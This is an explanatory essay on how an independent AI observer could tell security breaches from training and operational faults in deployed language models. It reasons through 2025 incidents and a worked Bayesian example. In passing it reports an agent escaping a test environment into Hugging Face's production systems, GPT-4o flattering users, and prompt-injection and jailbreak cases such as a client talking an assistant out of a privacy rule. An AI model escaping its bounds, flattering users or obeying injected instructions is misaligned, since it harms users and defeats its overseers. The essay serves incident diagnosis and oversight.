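# Using an independent AI observer to tell a security breach from poor training

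## The question an observer is meant to answer

Companies now let AI models advise customers, read private documents and carry out transactions. When such a model starts to do harm, someone has to find out why. The first two explanations considered are usually a security breach, in which an attacker interfered with the model, its data, its inputs or the software around it, and a training fault, in which the model learned the harmful behaviour in training without anyone planting it. One proposal is to have a second AI system, an observer, watch the first and diagnose the cause of its behaviour. The observer would not answer to the developer that trained the model or to the operator that runs it in a product. Its diagnosis would be a reasoned finding on which cause or causes produced the behaviour, with a stated degree of confidence.

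*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which a regulated financial advisory firm deploys an assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant follows standing instructions from the firm, looks things up in a document store, uses each customer's interaction history and can execute transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. The paper lists five plausible causes, which would all look much the same to a client.

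| Candidate cause | What would have happened | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Someone slipped harmful examples into the data for a late round of the model's training | Clean the data, then retrain or go back to an earlier model |
| Corrupted retrieval entry | A false document sits in the store that the assistant consults | Remove the document and restrict who can add to the store |
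| Prompt injection | An email, web page or other text that the assistant reads carries hidden instructions | Filter outside text and keep it apart from instructions |
| Model update | The supplier replaced the model, and the new version behaves differently | Go back to the previous version while the supplier looks for the change |
| Weak authorisation of tools | The surrounding software let through a transaction that it should have blocked | Tighten permissions and require human approval |

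The repairs differ because the causes are in different places. Retraining the model won't correct a false document, which the retrained model will read too, and a tendency learned in training will remain after the document is deleted. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, pair each stage of a system's life with its own defences: poisoning scans for training data, lists of approved sources for retrieval stores, and minimal privileges for tools. The distinction also matters to insurers. A poisoned dataset, an adversarial prompt and a flawed system prompt "demand very different preventive measures", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents. Engineers who protect power grids and factories met the problem earlier, and *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical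 Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that a wrong classification can lead to the wrong remedy and then to severe disruption.

The cause also affects where else there may be problems. If an attacker got in, the firm should ask what other systems the attacker reached. If the model learned the behaviour from ordinary data, every other firm that uses the same model may have the same problem, and searching for an intruder will not help them.

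The five causes can also combine. Weak authorisation could explain the transaction, but not the weeks of bad advice before it. Something else must have produced that advice, which the weak check then allowed to cause a loss. An observer that stopped after finding that the policy check failed would miss the most important cause, which is whatever produced the bad advice.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

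The model is only one part of what the firm runs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also count prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators as parts of the system. A few of these matter most in the financial case.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its output fits the data and feedback the developer supplies. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of the same process, here perhaps on examples of financial advice. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as a list of rules, so nobody can open the weights and find a line that reads "recommend this product". Whether someone planted that preference or it arose by accident, it is stored among billions of numbers.

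Even the developer can struggle to explain an accidental flaw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, which made the model overly flattering. OpenAI had the weights, the data and the training records, and there was no suggestion of an attacker. It could still only hypothesise that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

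The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares the system prompt to the core program logic of ordinary software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. One added sentence can therefore change everything the assistant does without changing the weights. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who saw only the conversations might well have blamed the training data.

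The retrieval store is a collection of documents that the model consults while answering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes the usual mechanism. A component called a retriever turns the client's question into a numerical form, searches an index for passages with similar numerical forms, and adds those passages to the text the model reads. A false product sheet in the store can therefore reach the model just by resembling the questions that clients ask, without anyone having access to the model. The sheet may be a forgery or a genuine document that someone forgot to withdraw.

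Tools turn text into action. An agent (a model that acts through tools) plans, selects a tool, executes it, takes in the result and repeats this loop until it finishes or gives up. The firm's transaction tool turned bad advice into a bad transaction. Tools also increase the damage when another part fails. Ezell and colleagues cite an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge by putting malicious instructions in an email. The email delivered the instructions, but the attack could expose that information only because the assistant had access to private data.

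Finally, the logs record prompts, responses, tool calls and policy checks. Incomplete or false logs can mislead an investigator, though they don't steer clients toward anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list monitoring logs among the things an attacker may poison, and they point out that insiders can abuse their access to the logs.

### Passive and active observers

A passive observer records and analyses what the watched system does without changing it. At the financial firm, it might read every log, find the day the steering began, and check whether a new document or model version arrived just before. An active observer queries, tests, alters or stops the watched system. It might ask the assistant the same client's question twice, with and without the suspicious document in the store, or block the transaction tool while it investigates.

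The passive observer has to wait for events that allow an informative comparison, and the suspicious document and the new model version may well have arrived on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. The active observer can make the comparison itself, but it then also influences the assistant, so its own actions have to be recorded too.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a class of oversight programs called "AI Guardians". Some would monitor other AI systems. One might, for example, check that a self-driving car did not learn to speed from the drivers around it. Others would audit or enforce. The most relevant guardian here is the "interrogator". Their example is a company that has bought several hundred drones of a make that keeps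 crashing and wants to know whether the crashes were intentional (perhaps the work of employees who oppose drones) or came from a flaw in the drone's design or in the AI that operates it. The financial firm faces the same question, without the possibility of a hardware flaw.

The Etzionis gave three reasons for not relying on a human expert. The watched systems go on learning after release, so they drift from their original guidelines faster than a person can follow. They are opaque, sometimes even to their own programmers. And they make many choices on their own. *Keeping AI Legal*, a companion article by Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), applies this reasoning to a bank whose loan program turns down a disproportionate number of African American applicants. The question is whether the bank told its programmers to use race or the program learned on its own that race could stand in for class, education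 and geography. They argued that an expert witness could not find the answer by examining the program, which keeps no record of the steps that led to its decisions.

This is a good argument that people need help, but a weaker one that an AI interrogator can provide it. If the program kept no record of its steps, the interrogator has none either, and the article offers no method for recovering one. The first of the three reasons also fits today's assistants imperfectly, because the weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed between updates. The day-to-day changes are mostly in the material around the model, such as its documents, memory and settings, and a person can read much of that given time. The case for an AI observer of the financial assistant rests more on how much it can read, and how quickly, than on any special insight into other machines.

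The Etzionis also compared a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison works for stopping a system but doesn't apply to the interrogator, because a breaker responds to excess current in the same way whether a wire has frayed or somebody has cut it.

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, came close to formally defining the passive observer. Their "external observation system" records the events under investigation in a log and has no influence on them. They illustrated its weaknesses with their running example of a broken vase, in which a cleaning robot is a suspect. A human witness may lie, someone may tamper with a video recording, and both the witness and the recording may miss the faint earthquake that actually knocked over the vase.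 They therefore wanted records to be sound, complete and tamper-proof, and they accepted that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best available answer.

Kacianka and colleagues also use the example of a drone, one that strays into restricted airspace. The suspects are the pilot, a malicious third party and a technical failure. To find the cause, they combine the log with a model of how the drone should behave, then ask a counterfactual question: would the drone have ended up there without this event? In one log, the pilot repeats the command to go left, and the drone goes left. Without those commands it would have hovered, so the pilot is the cause. In another log, the pilot gives the command once and then nothing. The drone should hover, but it keeps going left. This more or less clears the pilot, but the short log doesn't show whether the flight controller broke or an attacker took it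 over. They say only that the investigation would have to continue. They were unsure how far anyone could automate the reasoning, so they aimed to produce a list of candidate causes and suspects for a human to judge.

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Their list of founding questions includes "Did the failure result from malicious actions?", along with what happened, where, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They noted that training can introduce faults by accident, through a badly specified objective or an unrepresentative dataset, or on purpose, through data poisoning. They suggested that a dataset's modification history could help to tell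 which had occurred.

Forensics in this sense begins after the harm, which can be too late. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) describes a hypothetical attacker who changes a delivery drone's objective so that it drops a parcel on a person, then restores the original objective. Investigators who seize the drone find an ordinary delivery drone. An observer already watching might have recorded the change, which is probably the best reason to combine the forensic question with the Etzionis' standing guardian.

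### Watching is old, diagnosing is hard

The monitoring half of the proposal is already routine. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes monitoring of a model's inputs, internal computations and outputs, and notes that some developers have adopted a range of such techniques. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers also use AI models to screen training environments and to monitor training as it runs, though people review only part of what those monitors flag. A flag shows only that something looks wrong, and finding the cause is a different kind of work. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, makes the same distinction between recovering evidence, which most phases of an investigation do, and attribution, which interprets the evidence already recovered.

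Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested how well AI systems do this interpreting on 50 failed runs of AI agents for which people had already identified the first consequential error. The records were long, with a median of 286,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a single pass, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed answers. The researchers attribute this to a tendency of models in this role to settle early on a plausible cause and leave the rest of the record unread. Asking the model to reconsider barely helped (0.479), but asking it over several rounds to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined raised the score to 0.608. On short records, where little remained to find, the extra rounds often pushed the model from a right answer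 to a wrong one.

A score of about 0.6 would be weak grounds for telling a firm that it has been attacked. The test was also easier than the firm's problem in one respect, because it used ordinary failures on benchmark tasks and no intruder was trying to make an attack look like an accident. Real incidents can also be larger. Raj and colleagues point to a recent case in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had to work through more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what had happened, and each pass found evidence that earlier ones had missed.

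## Breach, training fault, and causes that are neither or both

Interference with a model, its data, its inputs or its surrounding software is a security breach only if it is unauthorised and changes the model's behaviour. A training fault is harmful behaviour that nobody planted and that comes from the data, the objective or the training procedure. An observer cannot prove one by ruling out the other, because the distinction mixes two questions.

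The cause of a problem can be in the model's weights, the inputs, the retrieval store or the surrounding software, which includes the system prompt, the tools and the machinery that runs the model. A separate question is whether someone without authority deliberately made the change. "Training fault" means that the cause is in the weights and that nobody did this, while "security breach" means that somebody did, in any of the four places.

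An operational fault is neither a breach nor a training fault. It occurs when the operator's own software, settings or instructions cause the harm, with no attacker and no flaw in training. One example is a financial firm telling its assistant to "always close the sale".

"Breach" here refers to the cause of a model's behaviour, not its effect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a breach, but that alone doesn't mean anyone had tampered with the agents.

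### Sorting causes by place and authority

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven root causes for investigators to consider: data poisoning, backdoor insertion, prompt injection, poisoning of the retrieval store, jailbreaks, model drift, and supply chain compromise, which includes swapping one model for another. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its rules, and drift is a change over time in how a model behaves in use.

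The list of possible causes includes a null hypothesis, which an investigator assumes until the evidence overturns it. Here, the null hypothesis is that a faithfully functioning model did harm without an attack. Including it means investigators don't have to start by assuming that every incident is hostile.

| Where the cause sits | Someone without authority made the change | Nobody without authority made a change |
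|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data poisoning; inserted backdoor; substituted model | Training fault, including a natural backdoor (a weakness that acts like a planted one but came from ordinary training); drift after a supplier's update |
| Inputs | Prompt injection; jailbreak | Innocent but unusual requests; drift as clients begin to ask different things |
| Retrieval store | Poisoned entry | Outdated or mistaken document; drift as the collection changes |
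| Surrounding software | Compromised component; unapproved change to the system prompt | Badly worded instruction; wrong setting; software bug; weak permissions |

Every cause in the middle column is a breach. Among the causes with no intruder, those in the weights are training faults and most of the rest are operational faults. Innocent requests are an exception. An ordinary question may trigger a harmful answer, but the observer should look elsewhere for the cause. Drift appears in three rows because the word describes how behaviour changed over time, not why.

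The null hypothesis covers much of the right-hand column, but not all of it. If a bug in the surrounding software garbles a model's output, the model isn't functioning faithfully, though nobody has attacked it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list has no entry for such a bug, or for weak authorisation of tools, which they name as a suspected cause in the financial case. Even where the null hypothesis fits, the firm still has to work out whether to retrain the model or rewrite the prompt.

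One kind of cause doesn't fit the table well. Suppose a developer trains a model, on purpose and with full authority, to favour the developer's own products. Someone planted the behaviour, so it isn't a training fault, and the developer had authority, so it isn't a breach. An observer that found this should simply report a deliberate design choice. (If an operator does the same through the system prompt, the definition of operational fault covers it, though "fault" is a polite word for it.)

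An older scheme sorts machine learning failures only by whether they were intentional. Baggili and Behzadan used this distinction to separate accidental training faults from data poisoning. It is simpler, but it doesn't identify where the failure occurred, and so doesn't show what to repair. It also leaves open whose intention counts and what they had to intend. An operator who writes a bad instruction writes it intentionally, and an employee may change a prompt without permission because they sincerely believe it will help. A breach requires that someone deliberately made a change they had no authority to make, whether or not they wanted the harm.

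### Four hard examples

A developer trains a model on web pages without screening them. An attacker has put poisoned examples on a page he owns, hoping that somebody will train on it. This is a breach because the attacker planted the behaviour without authority over the model, even though he had every right to edit his own page. The developer's carelessness helped him, and it may matter a great deal in deciding who pays for the damage, but the case is still a breach.

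Now suppose that the page's author wasn't thinking about AI and just wrote something false. The developer collects the same words and the model learns the same behaviour, but this time the cause is a training fault. Because the data and weights are identical in both cases, an observer that has them can't tell which case occurred without learning something about the author.

In a prompt injection, a hidden instruction in an email, for example, redirects the assistant. The instruction is a breach, but it works partly because training taught the model to follow instructions and didn't teach it to check where they came from. Whether training also deserves blame is best judged by comparing the model with others available at the time. If others would have ignored the same email, training is partly to blame, and the verdict is a combination. The verdict is breach alone if they would all have obeyed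 it. Without this comparison, nearly every successful injection would count as a combination, so the verdict wouldn't help distinguish one case from another.

An authorised user can also commit a breach. Suppose a client of the financial firm claims to be a compliance officer, talks the assistant out of one of its rules and gets it to reveal another client's holdings. This jailbreak is a breach because the client was allowed to type anything into the chat box but had no authority to remove the rule. A tester hired by the firm to try the same trick would have had that authority. A client who gets the same answer by asking an odd question in good faith hasn't breached anything; the flaw is in the model or its permissions. The transcripts might be nearly the same in all three cases.

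By the definition used here, an employee's unauthorised change is a breach even if the employee meant well and nobody broke in from outside. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces a since-deleted post by Igor Babuschkin of xAI, Grok's developer. Babuschkin described an employee who pushed a prompt change "that they thought would help" without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. If company rules had let the employee edit prompts without approval, the same edit would have been an operational fault. The prompt's text would be identical in both cases, so an observer would need the approval records to tell them apart.

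### The but-for test and joint causes

The counterfactual question Kacianka and colleagues asked about their stray drone is what lawyers call the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

The but-for test can identify two causes of the same harm. Suppose the harm occurs if and only if an email contains a hidden instruction and the model is gullible enough to obey it. Removing either the instruction or the gullibility would prevent the harm, so both are but-for causes. Finding one does not rule out the other, because causes are not shares of a fixed total.

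The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose that poisoned weights and a false product sheet in the retrieval store would each have been enough to steer clients to the fraudulent product. If the firm removes only one, the steering continues, so neither passes the test. The firm can instead remove both, confirm that the steering stops, and then put them back one at a time.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's worked version of the financial case shows how easy it is to confuse a sufficient cause with a necessary one. The model's supplier links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, while the firm finds that the suspicious retrieval entry alone does not reproduce it. This finding does not clear the entry, because the firm tested whether the entry was sufficient to cause the steering, and the but-for test is about whether it was necessary. A poisoned model might recommend the product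 only when it retrieves an entry that describes it. To check, the firm would have to remove the entry and leave the poisoned model in place.

The but-for test alone counts too many things as causes. It would include the firm's decision to use an assistant, because without that decision the assistant could not have given bad advice. An observer should probably report only the but-for causes that depart from what the developer and operator had approved, or from what they could reasonably have expected of each other. Deciding what counts as a departure is a judgment about standards, so two honest observers could agree on every fact and still disagree about which causes to list.

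Language models choose their words partly at random, so removing a cause may make a harmful answer rarer without eliminating it. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 1 in 100 conversations without a hidden instruction and in 21 in 100 with it. If the instruction never prevents harm that would otherwise have occurred, about 20 of every 21 harmful conversations with the instruction would not have been harmful without it, but nobody can tell which ones.

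### GPT-4o, April 2025

These definitions can be applied to four incidents from 2025, because the company involved in each published its own account of the cause. In the first, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

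OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights toward answers that score well. According to the later post, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

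That makes it a training fault, although OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The evidence that the update caused the problem is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. OpenAI restored the previous version of the model and described its responses as more balanced, which suggests that something in the update was responsible. But the rollback removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them were needed. To apply the but-for test to each change, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left one out, and the post mentions no such experiment.

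There was also a human cause. Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery. Its existing tests looked good, a small trial with users went well, and the company overruled the testers. The harm to users wouldn't have happened without that decision either, though the decision didn't shape the model's behaviour.

Outsiders had little evidence about the cause and could not examine the reward signals, where OpenAI located the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt. He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and found differences that he thought could explain the flattery. If he was right, the cause was at least partly operational. However, OpenAI says it changed the system prompt late on Sunday,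 the night before the rollback began, to reduce the flattery, so the differences may have been the remedy rather than the cause.

### Grok, May 2025

Grok's trouble in May was much easier to notice. When asked to confirm a baseball player's salary, it replied by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented the company's code review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed it. On this account, the incident was a breach by an insider, and its cause was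 in the software surrounding the model.

Outsiders could infer a surprising amount about where the fault lay. Jen Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, told Newsday that Grok gave the same answer almost regardless of what anyone said to it. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer. That is reasonable, because a bias learned in training would more likely have appeared on related topics than on baseball salaries. But Golbeck also supposed that whoever did it had made a mistake, so that the response appeared more often than intended. Her evidence was equally consistent with an authorised change that misfired and an unauthorised one.

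Others asked Grok itself. The columnist Zeynep Tufekci got it to produce what it called its verbatim system prompt, which included an instruction to accept the genocide narrative. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* warned that language models are notorious for convincing fabrications, and noted that in another exchange Grok had cited users' posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. Answers that repeat news coverage aren't independent evidence. Neither is Grok's remark, quoted by VentureBeat, that a "rogue employee" was responsible, a phrase xAI's statement doesn't use.

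There was some outside support for the claim that the prompt was to blame, but none for the claim that the change was unauthorised, and the verdict depends on that second claim. xAI gave no names and didn't say exactly what had changed, and Platformer reports that someone deleted many of the replies within hours. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. A second unauthorised change in three months is quite possible at a company with weak controls, but a company that didn't want to take responsibility for its decisions would give the same explanation, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the case.

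### Grok, July 2025

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so the public could review them. The next incident came on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes.

This time xAI blamed its own code update, made upstream of the bot at about 11 pm on 7 July, which unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. To find which instructions were responsible, xAI ran ablations, which apply the but-for test by removing parts one at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It identified three lines, which told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post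 it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

By the table, this is an operational fault. xAI went further and said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*). The ablations, as xAI described them, show that the lines were necessary for the behavior, but not that the model played no part in it. The three instructions are fairly mild, and a person would not usually take them as a request to praise Hitler. Perhaps any model would have responded this way when hostile users set the tone, or perhaps training had made this one unusually likely to. Testing other models with the same lines and posts would help to decide between these explanations, but xAI's statement reports no such comparison.

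There were rival explanations at the time. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which attributes the posts to users' inputs and suggests that the model was too easily manipulated. Over the holiday weekend before the incident, xAI had also changed its published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to that change and judged that Grok's training had likely played a role, though she wrote before xAI gave its account. The timing favours the code update, which came only hours before the worst posts, but all three causes could have been needed.

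Willison made the one concrete outside check and found that the line about people who are politically correct did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. This doesn't contradict xAI, since instructions that entered through other code would be missing from the published file. But the published prompts, xAI's remedy from May, had left out the text that mattered in July, so no outsider could confirm when that text was live or what else was there. The Decoder observed that xAI had disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked the company what checks it had added after May and whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

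### Claude, August and September 2025

The problems with Anthropic's Claude models were less dramatic, but they were the hardest of the four cases to diagnose. From early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, while others saw nothing wrong. A few who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

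The first bug began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug, a misconfiguration on 25 August, caused the stray characters. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which triggered a hidden flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The flaw sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

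All three are operational faults, and they also show that causes can combine to produce a failure without an attacker. The compiler flaw predated the incident, but a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 had been hiding it. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Neither the flaw nor the removal of the workaround would have caused the errors on its own.

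Anthropic needed weeks to diagnose the bugs, even with access to the weights, logs and code. Its standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 and remained unsure whether it had affected that model, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

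Outsiders could check some of this. The same models also ran on Amazon's and Google's platforms, where the second and third bugs didn't occur and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who had sent the same questions to two platforms over those weeks might have noticed the difference and concluded that the weights weren't to blame. Anthropic also gave the engineers who developed the faulty operation a short program that triggers the compiler flaw, so people outside the company could confirm that the flaw was real. Only Anthropic could investigate whether the flaw caused a particular user's bad answer, or whether its assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load was true. If it had lowered quality for those reasons, that would have been a deliberate choice rather than a bug.

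### The verdicts an observer needs

An observer that could answer only "breach" or "training fault" would have had no correct answer for Grok in July or for Claude, so it also needs a verdict for operational faults. These four incidents can't show how common such faults are, because they are all ones that companies chose to explain in public.

The observer should also be able to report "both", but that finding is of little use unless it names each cause and gives the evidence that each was needed. It should give a verdict on each behaviour rather than on the incident as a whole. At the financial firm, the bad advice and the transaction need separate verdicts.

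The observer needs five possible verdicts: breach, training fault, operational fault, combination and "undetermined". The last means that the evidence doesn't favour any cause strongly enough. It is easy to confuse with the null hypothesis that no attack took place, which is a finding that needs support. An observer that searches poor records and finds no intruder should report "undetermined" rather than "no attack took place".

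Often the observer will be able to make only half of the diagnosis. In May 2025, an outsider could have said with fair confidence that the cause of Grok's replies was in its instructions, but almost nothing about whether the person who changed them had permission. It is better for the observer to report separately where the cause is and whether the change was authorized, each with its own degree of confidence, because a single label would either omit what is known or claim more than is known. Knowing only where the cause was, xAI's engineers could have restored the old prompt without waiting for the approval records.

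## How evidence separates one cause from another

To judge how confident to be in a diagnosis, an observer has to know how strongly each piece of evidence favours one cause over another. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one cause than under the other.

### Detecting harm and diagnosing it

Suppose the financial firm has an alarm that sounds when the assistant recommends one product far more often than usual. In an ordinary week, the chance of a false alarm is 1%. In a week when the assistant is steering clients toward the fraudulent product, the chance that the alarm sounds is 90%, whether the steering comes from an attacker or from training. (These figures are invented, as are all the later ones about the firm.)

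The alarm is a very good detector, because it is 90 times more likely to sound when the assistant is steering clients than when it isn't. But it can't help distinguish a breach from a training fault, because it is equally likely to sound under both. Its likelihood ratio for the two causes is therefore 1, so hearing it shouldn't change how likely someone thinks a breach is relative to a training fault. A more sensitive alarm would help only if it became more sensitive to one cause than to the other.

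An investigator can go a whole inquiry without being able to tell one cause from another. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version of the case, a regulator sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs. The regulator can use a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant, to show that the harmful advice is systematic. But it can't tell whether the cause is in the model or in the material the model reads, because either would produce the same advice.

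### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines a likelihood ratio with what the observer believed beforehand. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which here are the probability of a breach divided by the probability of a fault:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Assume for now that the steering has only two possible causes, a breach or a training fault, and that 5% of such incidents are breaches. This 5% is the prior probability of a breach, before the observer looks at the evidence. The prior odds of a breach are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

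The observer finds that the steering began just after an unscheduled change to the assistant's configuration. Suppose 80% of breaches begin this way, because attackers often have to change something, and 10% of training faults do so by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds of a breach become 8 to 19, so its probability is 8/27, or 29.6%.

Suppose that out of 1,000 incidents, 50 are breaches and 950 are training faults. Suspicious timing appears in 40 of the breaches (80%) and 95 of the faults (10%). Although the timing is eight times as common among breaches, only 40 of the 135 incidents that show it, or about 30%, are breaches. Someone who looked only at the 80% and ignored the base rate (how common each cause is to begin with) would probably conclude that the firm had been attacked.

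Next, the observer runs an integrity check, which compares the weights in use with a stored copy that someone has verified. Suppose the weights fail this check in 30% of breaches and 0.1% of training faults. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 300, the odds of a breach become 2,400 to 19, and the probability rises to 99.2%. If they pass, the ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.999, or about 0.7, and the probability falls only from 29.6% to 22.8%.

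A failed check is strong evidence of a breach because a check rarely fails for any other reason, but a passed check is only weak evidence against one because most breaches would also pass. An attacker who edits the system prompt or plants a false document doesn't change the weights. Poisoned training data does change them, but if the firm stored its copy after the poisoning, the copy has the same flaw and the two will match. In this example, a breach is still more than four times as probable after a passed check as it was at the start.

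The 99.2% probability of a breach depends heavily on the assumption that innocent mistakes, such as loading an old model file, make the check fail in only 0.1% of training faults. If they made it fail in 1%, the probability would be 92.7%. The true rate is hard to know because, by a standard rule of thumb, the firm would need about 3,000 checks made when there was no breach, without a single failure, to be reasonably sure that the rate was no higher than 0.1%.

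### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause. That means the weights fail the check equally often in breaches with and without an unscheduled configuration change, and likewise in training faults. Both assumptions could easily be wrong.

Some attackers may change the settings and others the weights, with few doing both. Since 80% of breaches involve the suspicious timing and 30% involve a failed check, at least 10% must involve both. If only 10% do, the check will fail in just one in eight of the breaches with suspicious timing. A careless deployment might also both change the settings and load the wrong model file. If every failed check among training faults happened that way, the check would fail in 1% of the training faults with suspicious timing. Under both assumptions, the likelihood ratio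 for a failed check would be 12.5 instead of 300, and the probability of a breach would be 84.0% instead of 99.2%, even though none of the original percentages has changed.

Counting the same fact twice is a cruder version of this mistake. If two monitoring tools report the configuration change from the same log, and the observer multiplies by 8 for each, the probability of a breach rises from 29.6% to 77.1% although it has learned nothing new. (Two observers that tend to make the same errors create a similar problem.)

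### Adding operational faults

The example also left out operational faults, and one would expect to find an unscheduled configuration change before such a fault. Both of Grok's incidents in 2025 followed a change to the software around the model, but xAI said only the May change was unauthorised.

Suppose that 5% of incidents are breaches, 20% are operational faults and 75% are training faults, and that 60% of the operational faults follow an unscheduled change. With three causes, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that cause, then divides by the total:

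| Cause | Prior | Probability of the suspicious timing | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 5% | 0.8 | 17.0% |
| Operational fault | 20% | 0.6 | 51.1% |
| Training fault | 75% | 0.1 | 31.9% |

Operational fault is now the most probable explanation. The timing is eight times as probable under a breach as under a training fault, but only about 1.3 times as probable under a breach as under an operational fault. The timing is therefore good evidence that the cause is in the software around the model, but poor evidence about whether whoever made the change had permission. An observer that considered only breach and training fault would have assigned to a breach some of the probability that belongs to an operational fault.

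### Where a prior could come from

Going back to two causes and assuming independence again, the effect of the prior is easy to see:

| Prior probability of a breach | After the suspicious timing | If the weights then fail the check | If the weights then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 29.6% | 99.2% | 22.8% |
| 30% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 70.6% |

Suppose two people initially put the probability of a breach at 1% and 30%. If the weights fail the check, the two will nearly agree on how likely a breach is. If the weights pass, the first will think a breach very unlikely, while the second will think it the best explanation. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so their disagreement comes from their priors, and the observer needs a good reason for the prior it chooses.

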